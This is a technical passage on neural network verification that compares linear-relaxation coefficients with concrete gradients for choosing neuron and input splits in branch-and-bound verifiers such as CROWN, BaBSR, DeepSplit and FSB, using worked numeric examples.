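In the last hidden layer, the output coefficients and the derivatives with respect to outputs both equal the weights in c. The two signals can therefore differ on a neuron's output only if another hidden layer comes after it.

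### How the gates compare with backpropagation

| State of the neuron over the region | Gate for a gradient at x | Gate for a positive coefficient | Gate for a negative coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable | 1 if active at x, otherwise 0 | α | u/(u − l) |

The gradient and the relaxation coefficients differ only in the last row. If a region has no unstable neurons, the coefficients equal the gradient at every point in it. So the two signals tend to agree more as the search splits regions into smaller pieces.

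Wong and Kolter noted the similarity to backpropagation when they derived a similar bound in a different way. They wanted to train provably robust classifiers, so they needed a bound they could compute quickly at every training step. They started from the linear program for the triangle relaxation and took its dual, a second optimisation problem in which every permitted solution gives a valid lower bound on the first. They could compute such a solution with a backward pass through a network "almost identical to the backpropagation network". If α is free, the backward pass treats positive and negative coefficients differently at each unstable neuron, like a leaky ReLU. Wong and Kolter instead set α to u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line. The pass then multiplies coefficients of either sign by the same slope, so it is linear in the coefficients, as backpropagation is.

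*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extends the backward pass to networks with arbitrary connections and also compares it to backpropagation. When several later parts of a network use the same output, as with skip connections, the algorithm adds the coefficients passed back from each part, just as backpropagation adds gradients.

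*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) calls backpropagation and DeepPoly fundamentally different. Backpropagation carries the derivative of a single number and usually starts only at the last layer. DeepPoly carries constraints and starts from every layer, including convolutional layers that may have orders of magnitude more neurons than the last one. These differences mostly affect the work of finding l and u, and they are a good objection to the idea that the whole bound takes no more computation than a gradient. Once the verifier has these ranges, the final pass for the margin uses the same sequence of matrix products as backpropagation, with different gates and an extra constant to track.

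#### The upper slope as an average derivative

The gate u/(u − l) is the average derivative of the ReLU over the interval [l, u], since the derivative is 0 on a stretch of length −l and 1 on a stretch of length u. It is also the slope of the upper line. A neuron with range [−2, 18] has a gate of 0.9 because it is active on 90% of that interval.

A relaxation coefficient is only roughly the average gradient over the region, even for a single layer, because a neuron's z need not be spread evenly between l and u. In the toy network from the first section, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ has the range [−2, 1], which gives an upper slope of 1/3, but the neuron is active in only a quarter of the input region. In deeper layers, the computed range is often wider than the true one. The average-gradient interpretation also fails for positive coefficients unless α equals u/(u − l).

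With more layers, the gates also depend on one another. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and two first-layer neurons output max(0, x) and max(0, −x). A second-layer neuron has

z = max(0, x) + 0.5 max(0, −x) − 0.5

and its output reduces the margin. This neuron is active only when x is above 0.5. The derivative of its output with respect to x is therefore 1 on a quarter of the range and 0 on the rest, with an average of 0.25.

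All three neurons use their upper lines. Even if the verifier has the exact range of z, [−0.5, 0.5], every gate is 0.5. The backward pass gives the second-layer neuron's upper bound a slope of 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.125, half the true average. The two differ because multiplying the separate averages ignores that the second-layer neuron is active only when max(0, x) is active and never when max(0, −x) is.

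### Choosing the lower slope

Relaxation coefficients are not unique, because the verifier can choose the lower slope. Two verifiers can compute valid bounds for the same network over the same region and get different coefficients.

CROWN's adaptive rule sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as −l, and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the line and the ReLU, which is αl²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. Zhang and colleagues compared the rule with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives both lines the slope u/(u − l). The adaptive rule certified input changes that were 19 to 21% larger on a four-layer network for handwritten digits and 26% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network.

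A small area does not guarantee a good bound on the margin, though. The method in *Fast and Complete*, usually called α-CROWN, starts from slopes set by a quick rule and adjusts them by gradient steps to raise the lower bound itself. Here the gradient is the derivative of the bound with respect to the slopes, not the concrete gradient of the network. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time. (*Fast and Complete* prints a minimum over the slopes in its formula for the lower bound, but the aim is to maximise it, as Wang and colleagues write.)

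If l and u stay fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as a linear program with the full triangle relaxation. α-CROWN can do better than that program because it can also adjust the slopes used to compute l and u, which tightens the relaxation.

The toy network shows how much the slope α matters. Its margin is 0.55 + max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂), with z₁ = 2x₁. Only the first neuron uses a lower line, so α affects only the coefficient on x₁, which is 2α − 1/3. The coefficient on x₂ is 1/3 for every α.

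| Lower slope α of the first neuron | Coefficient on x₁ | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (CROWN's adaptive rule) | 5/3 | −1.78 |
| 1/2 (same slope as the upper line) | 2/3 | −0.78 |
| 0 | −1/3 | −0.45 |
| 1/6 (best slope) | 0 | −0.12 |

CROWN's rule gives the worst bound of the four here. The range of z₁ is [−2, 2], so slopes of 0 and 1 give relaxations of equal area, and the rule defaults to 1. The slope that gives the best bound reduces the coefficient on x₁ to zero, even though halving the range of x₁ is the better input split. Tuning the slope can therefore improve the bound while removing information that a splitting rule would need.

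### The worst point in closed form

The signs of the input coefficients give the worst point over a box, as the first section explained, and the minimum there has a simple formula. Let a be the row of input coefficients and suppose that every input may differ from its value in x₀ by at most ε. The minimum is

a x₀ + constant − ε × (sum of the absolute values of the entries of a).

If the inputs have different ranges, half the width of each input's range replaces ε. Similar formulas exist for other shapes of region. For a Euclidean ball of radius ε, for example, the length of a replaces the sum of absolute values. Large entries in a lower the minimum, which is why tuning α can shrink the input coefficients.

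Li and colleagues considered two other ways to find a worst point before choosing the closed form. A linear program would find the exact minimum of the relaxed network, but such solvers usually run on the CPU and would slow down a verifier that bounds thousands of problems at once on a GPU. An adversarial attack, which searches for an input where the real network violates the property, is faster. But if it fails, it does not give a point where the relaxed network violates the property. The closed form needs only coefficients that the verifier has already computed.

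However, it gives the point that minimizes one linear function, which may differ from the point that minimizes the full triangle relaxation, so Li and colleagues call it a proxy. In the toy network with α = 1/6, the coefficient on x₁ is zero, so every x₁ gives the same bound when x₂ = 0. Their rule sets an input with a zero coefficient to its lowest value, which gives x₁ = −1, but the triangle relaxation has its minimum at x₁ = 0.

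### What changes after a neuron split

After a split, the verifier can set l to 0 in the active case or u to 0 in the inactive case and repeat the backward pass, as *Fast and Complete* does. The neuron's gate is then exactly 1 or 0, respectively. But the verifier still minimises the linear function over the original input box, including points where the neuron is in the opposite state.

Wang and colleagues correct for this with an extra number β ≥ 0 for each split neuron. In the active case, they subtract β from the coefficient on z. Where z ≥ 0, this lowers the linear function or leaves it unchanged, so the bound stays valid. Where z < 0, it raises the function, which can remove a false minimum from the wrong side of the split. In the inactive case, they add β instead. The verifier tunes β together with α, and setting β to 0 gives the CROWN bound again.

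The coefficient on a split neuron's input is then no longer just its output coefficient times a gate, and this affects every earlier layer. Wang and colleagues compare results with the same basic splitting rule and a one-hour limit. They report that timeouts fell from 17% with *Fast and Complete* to 6% with β on the CIFAR-10 Base network, from 9% to 3% on Wide, and from 1% to 0% on Deep. The *Fast and Complete* figures come from that paper, so other differences between the two programs may explain part of the improvement.

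### A worked example with two neurons

Consider the margin

3.6 − max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂), with z₁ = x₁ + 1.5x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 2x₂,

where both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. Both neurons are unstable and reduce the margin, so the verifier uses their upper lines, and α plays no part. The ranges are [−2.5, 2.5] and [−3, 3], which give the lines 0.5z₁ + 1.25 and 0.5z₂ + 1.5. Substituting them gives

3.6 − (0.5z₁ + 1.25) − (0.5z₂ + 1.5) = 0.85 − 0.5z₁ − 0.5z₂.

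Replacing z₁ and z₂ with their weighted sums gives the linear bound

0.85 − x₁ + 0.25x₂.

The coefficient on x₁ is negative and the one on x₂ is positive, so the bound is lowest at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where it equals 0.85 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.4. Because this value is negative, it does not prove the property. The true margin at that point is 0.6, which is also its minimum over the whole region. The property therefore holds, and the difference of 1.0 is entirely relaxation error.

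| At the worst point | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| z | −0.5 | 3 |
| True output | 0 | 3 |
| Value of the upper line | 1 | 3 |
| Relaxation error | 1 | 0 |
| Relaxation coefficient on the output | −1 | −1 |
| Relaxation coefficient on z | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Concrete gradient with respect to z | 0 | −1 |

The first neuron causes the whole error, but it is inactive at the worst point, so its gradient with respect to z is zero. The second neuron has a nonzero gradient but no error. Multiplying gradient by error therefore gives both neurons a score of zero, while multiplying the output coefficient by error gives 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second.

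Splitting the first neuron proves the property. In the inactive case, the linear bound becomes 2.1 − 0.5x₁ + x₂, with a minimum of 0.6. In the active case, it becomes 2.1 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, with a minimum of 0.1.

Splitting the second neuron does not improve the overall bound. The inactive case has a bound of 1.1, but the active case has the bound 2.35 − 1.5x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is still −0.4 at the same worst point. Tuning β cannot raise this bound because z₂ is 3 at that point, so the point already satisfies the condition for the active case. Even if the verifier used that condition to tighten the range of z₁ to [−2.5, 1.75], the bound would rise only to −0.22.

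The two relaxation coefficients are equal, so only the errors at the worst point distinguish the neurons. If the verifier used each neuron's largest possible error instead, 1.25 for the first and 1.5 for the second, the coefficients would also lead it to split the second neuron. Because the network has only one hidden layer, the gradient with respect to each neuron's output equals its relaxation coefficient, −1 for both neurons. The example therefore shows a failure of the derivative with respect to z, not of every concrete gradient.

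The relaxation coefficients and the concrete gradient rank the two inputs differently. Both inputs have the same width, so the relaxation coefficients, −1 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, favour halving x₁. The concrete gradient at the worst point is −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which favours halving x₂.

| Input split | Bound in the lower half | Bound in the upper half | Proves the property? |
|---|---|---|---|
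| Halve x₁ | 1.23 | −0.03 | No |
| Halve x₂ | 0.03 | 0.60 | Yes |

Here the gradient leads to the better split, x₂, though by a narrow margin. The relaxation coefficient on x₂ is small because its effects through the two neurons, −0.75 and +1, nearly cancel. But halving x₂ narrows the ranges of both neurons more than halving x₁ does, because x₂ has the larger weight in each.

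## The arguments for coefficients over gradients, tested one by one

Li and colleagues give three reasons for using relaxation coefficients: they describe the bound that the verifier is meant to raise, stay nonzero where a neuron is inactive, and require no extra computation. In interpreting their experiments, they add that coefficients stay strong through many layers while gradients fade or become noisy. These claims are independent, so a rule that uses coefficients could work well even if some of the claims are wrong.

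### Alignment with the bound

A verifier splits a problem because its bound is too low, so Li and colleagues conclude that sensitivity should describe the relaxation rather than the real network. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) made an early version of this argument against choosing input splits by gradient bounds. Rubies-Royo and colleagues point out that a gradient bound can be very loose, and that even an accurate one may describe a linear piece that fills only a tiny part of the region. The relaxed neurons cause all the looseness, so they argue that a splitting rule should use information about those neurons.

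A network with two hidden layers shows the argument at its best. Both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and the first hidden layer has z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ + 2. The second hidden layer has a single neuron with

z₃ = max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂) − 3.5,

and the margin is 0.4 − max(0, z₃). The second neuron is always active, so z₃ equals the larger of the two inputs minus 1.5. It never exceeds −0.5. The third neuron is therefore always inactive, and the true margin is 0.4 everywhere.

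The linear relaxation is too loose to establish this. It replaces the first neuron with the upper line 0.5z₁ + 1, which gives z₃ the range [−2.5, 0.5] and makes the third neuron unstable. With the upper line (z₃ + 2.5)/6 for that neuron, the bound on the margin falls to −0.1 at the worst point, x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| At the worst point | First neuron | Third neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation error | 1 | 1/3 |
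| Relaxation coefficient on the output | −1/6 | −1 |
| Concrete gradient with respect to the output | 0 | −1 |
| Size of coefficient × error | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Size of gradient × error | 0 | 1/3 |
| Lower of the two bounds after a split, keeping the old range of z₃ | 0.07 | −0.1 |
| Lower of the two bounds after a split, updating the range of z₃ | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The gradient with respect to the first neuron's output is zero at every input, not just at the worst point, because the real margin does not depend on this neuron. But splitting the neuron proves the property, so here the gradient describes the real network accurately without helping the verifier. The coefficient scores add up to 0.5, the whole gap between the real margin and the bound, while the gradient scores account for only 1/3.

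However, both scores rank the third neuron first, and splitting it leaves the overall bound unchanged. The inactive case has a bound of 0.4, but the active case still has a bound of −0.1. No input makes the neuron active, but the relaxation does not rule that case out. The coefficients correctly divide the current gap among the neurons but still lead to the wrong split.

#### Why a neuron's share of the gap differs from the gain

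One reason is that a split can move the worst point. In the two-neuron example at the end of the previous section, the first neuron's coefficient times its error is 1. Fixing that neuron as active raises the bound at the old worst point by 1.5, from −0.4 to 1.1. But the worst point is now x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the bound is 0.1. The overall bound, which is the lower of the two new bounds, therefore rises by 0.5.

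The gain also depends on what the verifier recomputes after a split. In the network above, splitting the first neuron raises the overall bound by 1/6 if the verifier keeps the old range of z₃, and by 1/2 if it updates that range. The score is 1/6 in both cases, so the same coefficient can predict the gain well in one verifier and badly in another. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, note that updating the ranges in later layers after a split can take thousands of bound computations per problem in a medium-sized convolutional network. Their verifier computes the ranges only once, at the start of the search, because the time saved is worth more than the tighter bounds.

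A split also changes the coefficients in earlier layers, since it replaces one of the gates on the way back to them. De Palma and colleagues describe quick scores that leave out this effect, and they attribute the scores' efficiency to this "shortsightedness". Coefficients that the verifier computed before the split also lack β, the extra number for a split neuron. This could matter, as Wang and colleagues found that tuning β had a greater effect than tuning the lower slopes.

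A tighter range can even produce a looser bound. Suppose a neuron with a positive coefficient has the range [−2, 1.9]. CROWN's adaptive rule gives it a lower slope of 0, so its lower line is zero everywhere. If a split elsewhere tightens the range to [−1.8, 1.9], the rule switches to a slope of 1, and the line drops to −1.8 at the left end. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* reports that this behaviour rules out using one of its techniques in α,β-CROWN, because that technique relies on tighter ranges never loosening later bounds. The verifier can keep the parent problem's bound when the new one is worse, but the split then doesn't improve the bound.

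#### Input splits

Coefficients are a weaker guide to input splits. A linear bound over a box reaches its minimum at a corner, and halving an input's range leaves that corner in one of the two halves. If the linear bound stayed the same, its minimum in that half would not change. Any gain there has to come from the new relaxation lines computed after the split, which the old coefficients do not describe.

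The two-neuron example makes it possible to measure what the coefficients miss. Let the inputs range over [−r₁, r₁] and [−r₂, r₂] instead of [−1, 1]. The ranges of z₁ and z₂ stay symmetric, so both gates remain 1/2, and the lower bound on the margin is

3.6 − 2r₁ − 2r₂.

The bound is equally sensitive to the widths of the two inputs. The coefficients, −1 and 0.25, account for only r₁ + 0.25r₂ of the total. The remaining r₁ + 1.75r₂ comes from the constants of the upper lines, which grow as the neurons' ranges widen. Equal sensitivity fits the actual splits well, since halving either input's range gave nearly the same overall bound. The coefficients instead suggest that x₁ matters four times as much as x₂, and the concrete gradient at the worst point suggests that x₂ matters twice as much as x₁.

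The alignment argument therefore favours differentiating the whole bound, including the way its lines depend on the input ranges. Rubies-Royo and colleagues do something close to this. They use shadow prices, the rates at which the optimum of a linear program changes as its constraints move. They pass these rates forward through the layers to estimate every hidden neuron's l and u after each possible input split, then pick the split with the smallest total of −l × u over the neurons that would remain unstable. The estimate assumes that the rates stay constant while an input's range shrinks by half, which is a large change. The total also gives no extra weight to neurons with more influence on the margin.

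*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) likewise objects that a gradient at one point ignores how a split affects the looseness of the enclosure, the set guaranteed to contain every possible output. Its splitting rule multiplies each input's radius by the derivative of the enclosure's size with respect to that radius. This rule left fewer subproblems than a local gradient on ACAS Xu and safeNLP. But the result supports using a derivative of the enclosure's size, which is different from a relaxation coefficient.

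The default rule in α,β-CROWN uses quick scores only to make a shortlist, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) calls such scores "coarse approximations of the true post-split improvement". Even the true improvement from one split is an imperfect target, because the goal is to reduce the size of the whole search. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* simulates two consecutive splits near the top of the search tree, because a neuron with a promising first split may lead to poor progress later. It reports solving up to 57% more problems, although in one of its two verifiers the simulations also yield extra facts that shorten the search.

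### Zeros at inactive neurons

Li and colleagues also argue that the concrete gradient is zero at a neuron that is inactive at the worst point, whereas the relaxation coefficient "remains non-zero even in inactive regions". Whether this is true depends on which coefficient they mean.

If the gradient and the coefficient are both taken with respect to the neuron's output, neither involves the neuron's own gate, and most of the coefficient's advantage disappears. The rest comes from inactive neurons in later layers, as in the three-neuron network above.

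For the coefficient on z, the claim holds for neurons that use the upper line, whose slope is always positive. It fails when the output coefficient is positive and the lower slope is 0.

The exception is common under CROWN's adaptive rule, which sets α to 0 whenever −l is larger than u. Tuning the slopes may not remove it. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, α-CROWN clips each slope to [0, 1] after every tuning step, so a step that would make a slope negative sets it to exactly 0.

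This can affect the ranking, as it does in the toy network from the first section. With α = 0, the network's bound is −0.45 at the worst point, where the real margin is 1.55.

| At the worst point, with α = 0 | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| z | 2 | 1 |
| Relaxation error | 2 | 0 |
| Relaxation coefficient on the output | 1 | −1 |
| Relaxation coefficient on z | 0 | −1/3 |
| Concrete gradient with respect to z | 1 | −1 |

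The first neuron causes the entire gap of 2, and splitting it proves the property. But its coefficient on z is zero, so the coefficient times the error is zero for both neurons. The concrete gradient times the error is 2 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, which correctly identifies the first. This is the reverse of the two-neuron example in the previous section, where the gradient with respect to z was zero at the neuron that caused the error. Either signal can be zero at a neuron that causes error when the signal includes that neuron's own gate.

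The exception does not directly affect Li and colleagues' rule, because it scores every neuron with a positive coefficient as zero. They reason that the verifier can reduce the error of a lower line by tuning its slope, while only a split can improve an upper line. The neurons left in their ranking all use upper lines, whose slopes are above zero. In the toy network with the best slope, α = 1/6, their rule would split the second neuron, and that split also proves the property.

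A slope of 0 can still affect neurons in earlier layers. If all of an early neuron's paths to the margin pass through later neurons with positive coefficients and slopes of 0, even its output coefficient is zero. The zero is accurate for the current bound, which does not depend on the early neuron. But if the verifier fixes one of the later neurons as active, that neuron's slope becomes 1, and the early neuron's error can start to affect the bound. A verifier can prevent these zeros by using the slope u/(u − l) for both lines, as Wong and Kolter did. The quick scores that De Palma and colleagues describe use this slope.

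### The cost of a gradient

The verifier computes relaxation coefficients as part of its bound, so Li and colleagues count them as requiring no extra computation. A concrete gradient needs a forward and a backward pass through the real network. The search already does the forward pass when it tests the worst point, so computing the gradient there adds about one backward pass per problem.

How much that matters depends on how much work the bound takes:

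| How the verifier computes the bound | Approximate work for the bound | Extra work for a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps old ranges and fixed slopes | 1 backward pass | 1 backward pass |
| Recomputes all hidden ranges in an ACAS Xu network | 501 linear bounds | comparable to 1 more linear bound |
| Tunes the slopes for 20 steps | at least 20 backward passes | 1 backward pass |

The saving is substantial only in the first case. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* reports that tuning takes one full backward pass per step, so with 20 steps a gradient adds at most about 5% to the computation. The true share is smaller because the verifier also has to differentiate the bound with respect to the slopes. *Fast and Complete* plots one example with up to 200 steps, and at 200 steps the share would be 0.5% or less. Gradient computations can also use the kind of GPU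 batching that *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes for the bounds in α,β-CROWN.

Coefficients from tuned slopes still require no extra computation, because the last pass already computes them. But they depend on when the tuning stops, and tuning can remove useful information, as it did for x₁ in the toy network.

A rule that needs coefficients for some other set of slopes has to run its own backward pass. The quick scores with the slope u/(u − l) work this way, and De Palma and colleagues describe the computation they require as "a single gradient backpropagation". For such a rule, coefficients and gradients take essentially the same amount of work. De Palma and colleagues accepted considerably more computation per split. Their bounding method already needs many passes through the network, so they judged it worthwhile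 to compute bounds for up to two candidates per layer.

The rest of a score also takes some computation, whichever signal it uses. Li and colleagues report that their rule was often slightly slower than a simpler one on an easy benchmark of handwritten digits, which they attribute to constructing the worst point and measuring the errors there. If computing a gradient made each problem take 5% longer, the total time would stay the same if the gradient reduced the number of problems by about 5%. Splitting rules often differ by far more than that in the number of problems they produce, so computing time should decide between the two signals only when they lead to searches of nearly the same size.

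### Strength through many layers

Li and colleagues base their remaining argument on an experiment in which replacing coefficients with concrete gradients made the search far larger. They conclude that coefficients provide "robust guidance that penetrates network depth". But the experiment measured the size of the search, not the size of the coefficients at each layer.

A simple calculation shows what to expect in a random network. Suppose each hidden layer has n neurons and the weights are independent, with mean zero and variance 2/n. Let a be the row of coefficients on the outputs of one layer, and let dᵢ be the gate of neuron i. Entry j of the row for the layer before it is

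a₁d₁W₁ⱼ + a₂d₂W₂ⱼ + … + aₙdₙWₙⱼ.

Because the weights are independent, the cross terms average to zero, and the expected square of this entry is 2/n times the sum of all the aᵢ²dᵢ². The row has n such entries. Its expected squared length therefore changes at each layer by a factor of

2 × the mean squared gate.

For a gradient with half the gates open, the mean squared gate is 1/2 and the factor is 1. For the coefficients, suppose every neuron is unstable and has symmetric bounds, l = −u, so that every upper line has slope 1/2. If positive and negative coefficients contribute equally to the squared length, the factor is α² + 1/4.

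| Signal | Factor for the squared length, per layer | Length after 5 layers | Length after 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete gradient, half the gates open | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coefficients, lower slope 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Coefficients, lower slope 1 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 9.3 |
| Coefficients, lower slope 0 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.000001 |
| Coefficients, lower slope 0 for half the neurons and 1 for the rest | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.06 |

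Each length is the square root of the expected squared length, starting from 1. Coefficients shrink faster than gradients unless the lower slopes are large, and keeping the coefficients' length constant would require a slope of about 0.87. CROWN's adaptive rule gives a slope of 1 when the bounds are exactly symmetric, but 0 if they shift even slightly towards negative values, so the last row is a more plausible guide to that rule than the row for a slope of 1.

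This calculation is idealised. Trained weights are not independent, real bounds are not symmetric, and many neurons are stable, which brings the two signals closer together. If half of the stable neurons in the typical Base problem were active, a lower slope of 1/2 would give a factor of about 0.8 instead of 0.5. Ranges also tend to loosen in deeper layers, which changes the slopes. Still, the calculation shows that a linear relaxation's coefficients are not guaranteed to stay large.

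As with gradients, this shrinkage mainly distorts comparisons between neurons in different layers. Over four layers, an early neuron must have four times more relaxation error than a late one to get the same score if the lower slope is 1/2, and 16 times more if it is 0. De Palma and colleagues avoid much of this problem by choosing candidates from each layer separately and then comparing their actual bounds.

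#### A possible advantage in stability

Coefficients may have a different advantage in deep networks. If every gate is 1/2, the coefficients equal the average gradient when an independent coin flip opens or closes each gate. Averaging removes the part of the gradient that changes from one pattern of gates to another, so the coefficients shrink. Their squared length is 1/2^L after L layers, the same as the correlation that Balduzzi and colleagues derived for the gradients at two typical inputs.

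A small but stable signal can rank neurons better than a large one that depends heavily on the chosen point. This would be a reason to prefer coefficients in deep networks, though it concerns the signal's noise rather than its strength. The argument applies fully only when both relaxation lines have a slope of 1/2. If the lower line has a slope of 0 or 1, the gate depends on the sign of the coefficient, and the result is no longer an average gradient.

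Depth probably does not fully explain the experiment's results, because the gradient-based rule also performed badly on the Wide network, which has only three hidden ReLU layers.

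## How a sensitivity becomes a choice of neuron

A splitting score combines a sensitivity with an estimate of the error that the split would remove. Two rules that start from the same coefficients can choose different neurons because they estimate this error differently.

### A wide neuron with a tight line

Li and colleagues show why the estimate matters with the two neurons from the first section, whose ranges are [−2, 18] and [−4, 4]. Suppose both have an output coefficient of −1, so that the verifier uses their upper lines. (Li and colleagues give both neurons a weight of +1, but with positive coefficients the verifier would use the lower lines, and their own score would be zero for both.)

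| | Range [−2, 18] | Range [−4, 4] |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the range | 20 | 8 |
| Area between the ReLU and the upper line | 18 | 8 |
| Upper line | 0.9z + 1.8 | 0.5z + 2 |
| z at the worst point | 8 | 0 |
| True output there | 8 | 0 |
| Value of the upper line there | 9 | 2 |
| Relaxation error there | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Largest possible relaxation error | 1.8 | 2.0 |

A rule based on width or area would split the first neuron, which Li and colleagues call "wide but tight", although the second contributes twice as much error at the worst point.

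The example is a good argument against using width, but it does not show that a rule needs the worst point, because the largest possible errors, 1.8 and 2.0, already rank the neurons correctly. The worst point would matter if the second neuron had z = 3 there. Its error would then be only 0.5, and the wide neuron would be the better candidate even though the largest possible errors are unchanged.

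### BaBSR: the change in the constant

BaBSR, the rule that Bunel and colleagues introduced for neuron splits, estimates how much a split would raise the bound. An accurate estimate would take up to two backward passes per candidate. BaBSR instead scores every neuron after a single pass, using only the constant in the linear bound.

Let A be the coefficient on a neuron's output, b its bias, s = u/(u − l) the slope of its upper line, and h = −ul/(u − l) the height of that line at z = 0. BaBSR uses the slope s for the lower line too. The procedure is:

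1. Run one backward pass from the margin to get A for every neuron.
2. Find the neuron's present contribution to the constant. This is sAb, minus h|A| if A is negative.
3. Compare it with the contribution after a split, which is 0 in the inactive case and Ab in the active case.
4. Take the smaller of the two changes and ignore its sign.

As a formula,

score = | min(−sAb, (1 − s)Ab) + h × max(0, −A) |.

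The verifier splits the neuron with the highest score. Bunel and colleagues justify the shortcut by observing that, on their data sets, changes in these constants generally dominate the improvement when the weights in each layer have similar magnitudes. Splits in large convolutional layers with small kernels often improved the bound only slightly, so BaBSR ignores the neurons in such a layer until all the other scores are small.

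For a neuron with a negative coefficient, the formula simplifies to

|A| × the distance between the upper line and the ReLU at z = b.

The BaBSR score is thus also a product of sensitivity and relaxation error, but it measures the error at z = b, the value of z when every output of the previous layer is zero. If both neurons in the table have a bias of zero, their scores are 1.8 and 2.0, so BaBSR does not choose the wide neuron either.

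The point z = b may have little relevance to the region under study. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, it corresponds to an input of all zeros. That input could be a black image, even if the region contains only small changes to a bright photograph. Shifting the pixel scale and adjusting the first layer's biases to compensate would change these scores without changing the network's behaviour. The bias can even lie outside [l, u], where the upper line is below the ReLU and the absolute value turns a negative difference into a positive score.

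### Is BaBSR based on gradients?

The original definition of BaBSR takes A from the relaxed network, although Li and colleagues describe BaBSR as "the standard gradient-based heuristic". It uses the backward pass of Wong and Kolter, in which every unstable neuron has the gate u/(u − l) instead of 0 or 1. An advantage of Li and colleagues' rule over BaBSR would therefore not be evidence for using relaxation coefficients instead of concrete gradients. Bunel and colleagues contrast BaBSR with an earlier verifier, Neurify, which they say ranks neurons by gradient scores.

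The label may come from the resemblance between the two backward passes, or from the fact that a relaxation coefficient is a derivative of the linear bound, though not of the network. *Closing the Loop* uses "gradient" in the second sense. Its rule, which it presents as a generalisation of BaBSR, ranks splits by the size of the bound's gradient with respect to each node. For a neuron, this is the derivative with respect to z, which is 0.9 for the wide neuron above and 0.5 for the narrow one, so without an error term the rule would choose the wide neuron.

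BaBSR and the rule from Li and colleagues are both based on coefficients, so a better result for either one does not show that coefficients are better than gradients. The two rules differ in the point where they measure the error, in the slopes of the lower lines, and in how they treat neurons with positive coefficients. Li and colleagues compare coefficients with gradients more directly in a separate experiment, where they replace the coefficients in their own rule with concrete gradients.

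### DeepSplit: effects on later neurons

BaBSR leaves out the tighter ranges that a split can bring to later layers. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2021), in *DEEPSPLIT*, distinguish three effects of splitting a neuron:

- The direct effect is that the neuron's own relaxation error disappears.
- The indirect effect is that later neurons get tighter ranges, and so tighter relaxation lines.
- The propagation effect is that the bound now passes through the exact ReLU instead of the neuron's lower line.

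Their score includes the first two. They leave out the third because their tests suggested that it makes little difference in ReLU networks.

The direct part builds on VeriNet, the earlier verifier by Henriksen and Lomuscio, which they describe in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (2020). VeriNet works forwards through the network and keeps one linear function of the inputs for every neuron, calculated as if all earlier neurons used their lower lines. It also keeps an error for each earlier unstable neuron, which is how much the function could change if that neuron used its upper line instead. Since VeriNet gives both lines the slope u/(u − l), each error starts as h and is then multiplied by the weights and slopes along the way.

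When the margin is a single output, a neuron's direct score is the size of its error at that output if the error lowers the bound, and zero otherwise. Because the forward pass multiplies by the same weights and slopes as BaBSR's backward pass, the direct score with VeriNet's parallel lines is h|A| when the coefficient A is negative, which is also BaBSR's score for a neuron with zero bias.

The indirect part starts from an estimate of how much a split narrows each later neuron's range. Let E be the error that neuron i passes on to a later unstable neuron j. If E is positive, splitting i should lower j's upper bound u by about E. Neuron j's relaxation error vanishes completely once u reaches zero, so E/u estimates the fraction of the error that the split removes. If E is negative, the same reasoning gives E/l. The full score is then

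score(i) = direct(i) + sum over later unstable neurons j of (fraction for j) × score(j).

The verifier starts with the last hidden layer, where only the direct part exists, and works backwards.

In the three-neuron network from the previous section, the direct scores are 1/6 for the first neuron and 5/12 for the third. The direct part alone would therefore select the third neuron, but splitting it does not improve the bound. The first neuron passes an error of 1 to the third, whose upper bound is only 0.5, so splitting the first should remove all of the third neuron's error. The formula gives a fraction of 2 and a total score of 1 for the first neuron. Capping the fraction at 1 would give a total of 7/12, still more than 5/12. The full score therefore selects the first neuron, and splitting it proves the property.

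Henriksen and Lomuscio tested the indirect part on a small handwritten-digit network with two layers of 256 neurons. DeepSplit solved the same number of cases, 75, with and without it, but removing it raised the average number of branches from 8,643 to 174,040 and the time from 31.6 to 429.9 seconds.

This result applies to a verifier that recomputes the ranges in later layers after every split. In a verifier that keeps the old ranges, like the one by De Palma and colleagues, most of the indirect effect never occurs, so a score that counts it would be too high for early neurons.

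### FSB: trying out a shortlist

Filtered smart branching, or FSB, uses quick scores only to select candidates. De Palma and colleagues compute two scores for every neuron in one backward pass. The main score is a modified version of BaBSR's, and the backup score is h|A| for neurons with negative coefficients and zero for the rest. FSB then works as follows:

1. In each hidden layer, take the neuron with the highest main score and the neuron with the highest backup score.
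2. For each candidate, compute a lower bound for the active case and another for the inactive case. Use the tighter of the bounds from CROWN and from Wong and Kolter's method.
3. Record the lower of the two, since the verifier must eventually prove both cases.
4. Split the candidate for which this number is highest.

The CIFAR-10 Deep network has five hidden ReLU layers, so this means at most ten candidates and 20 bounds per split, while testing every neuron could require thousands of bounds.

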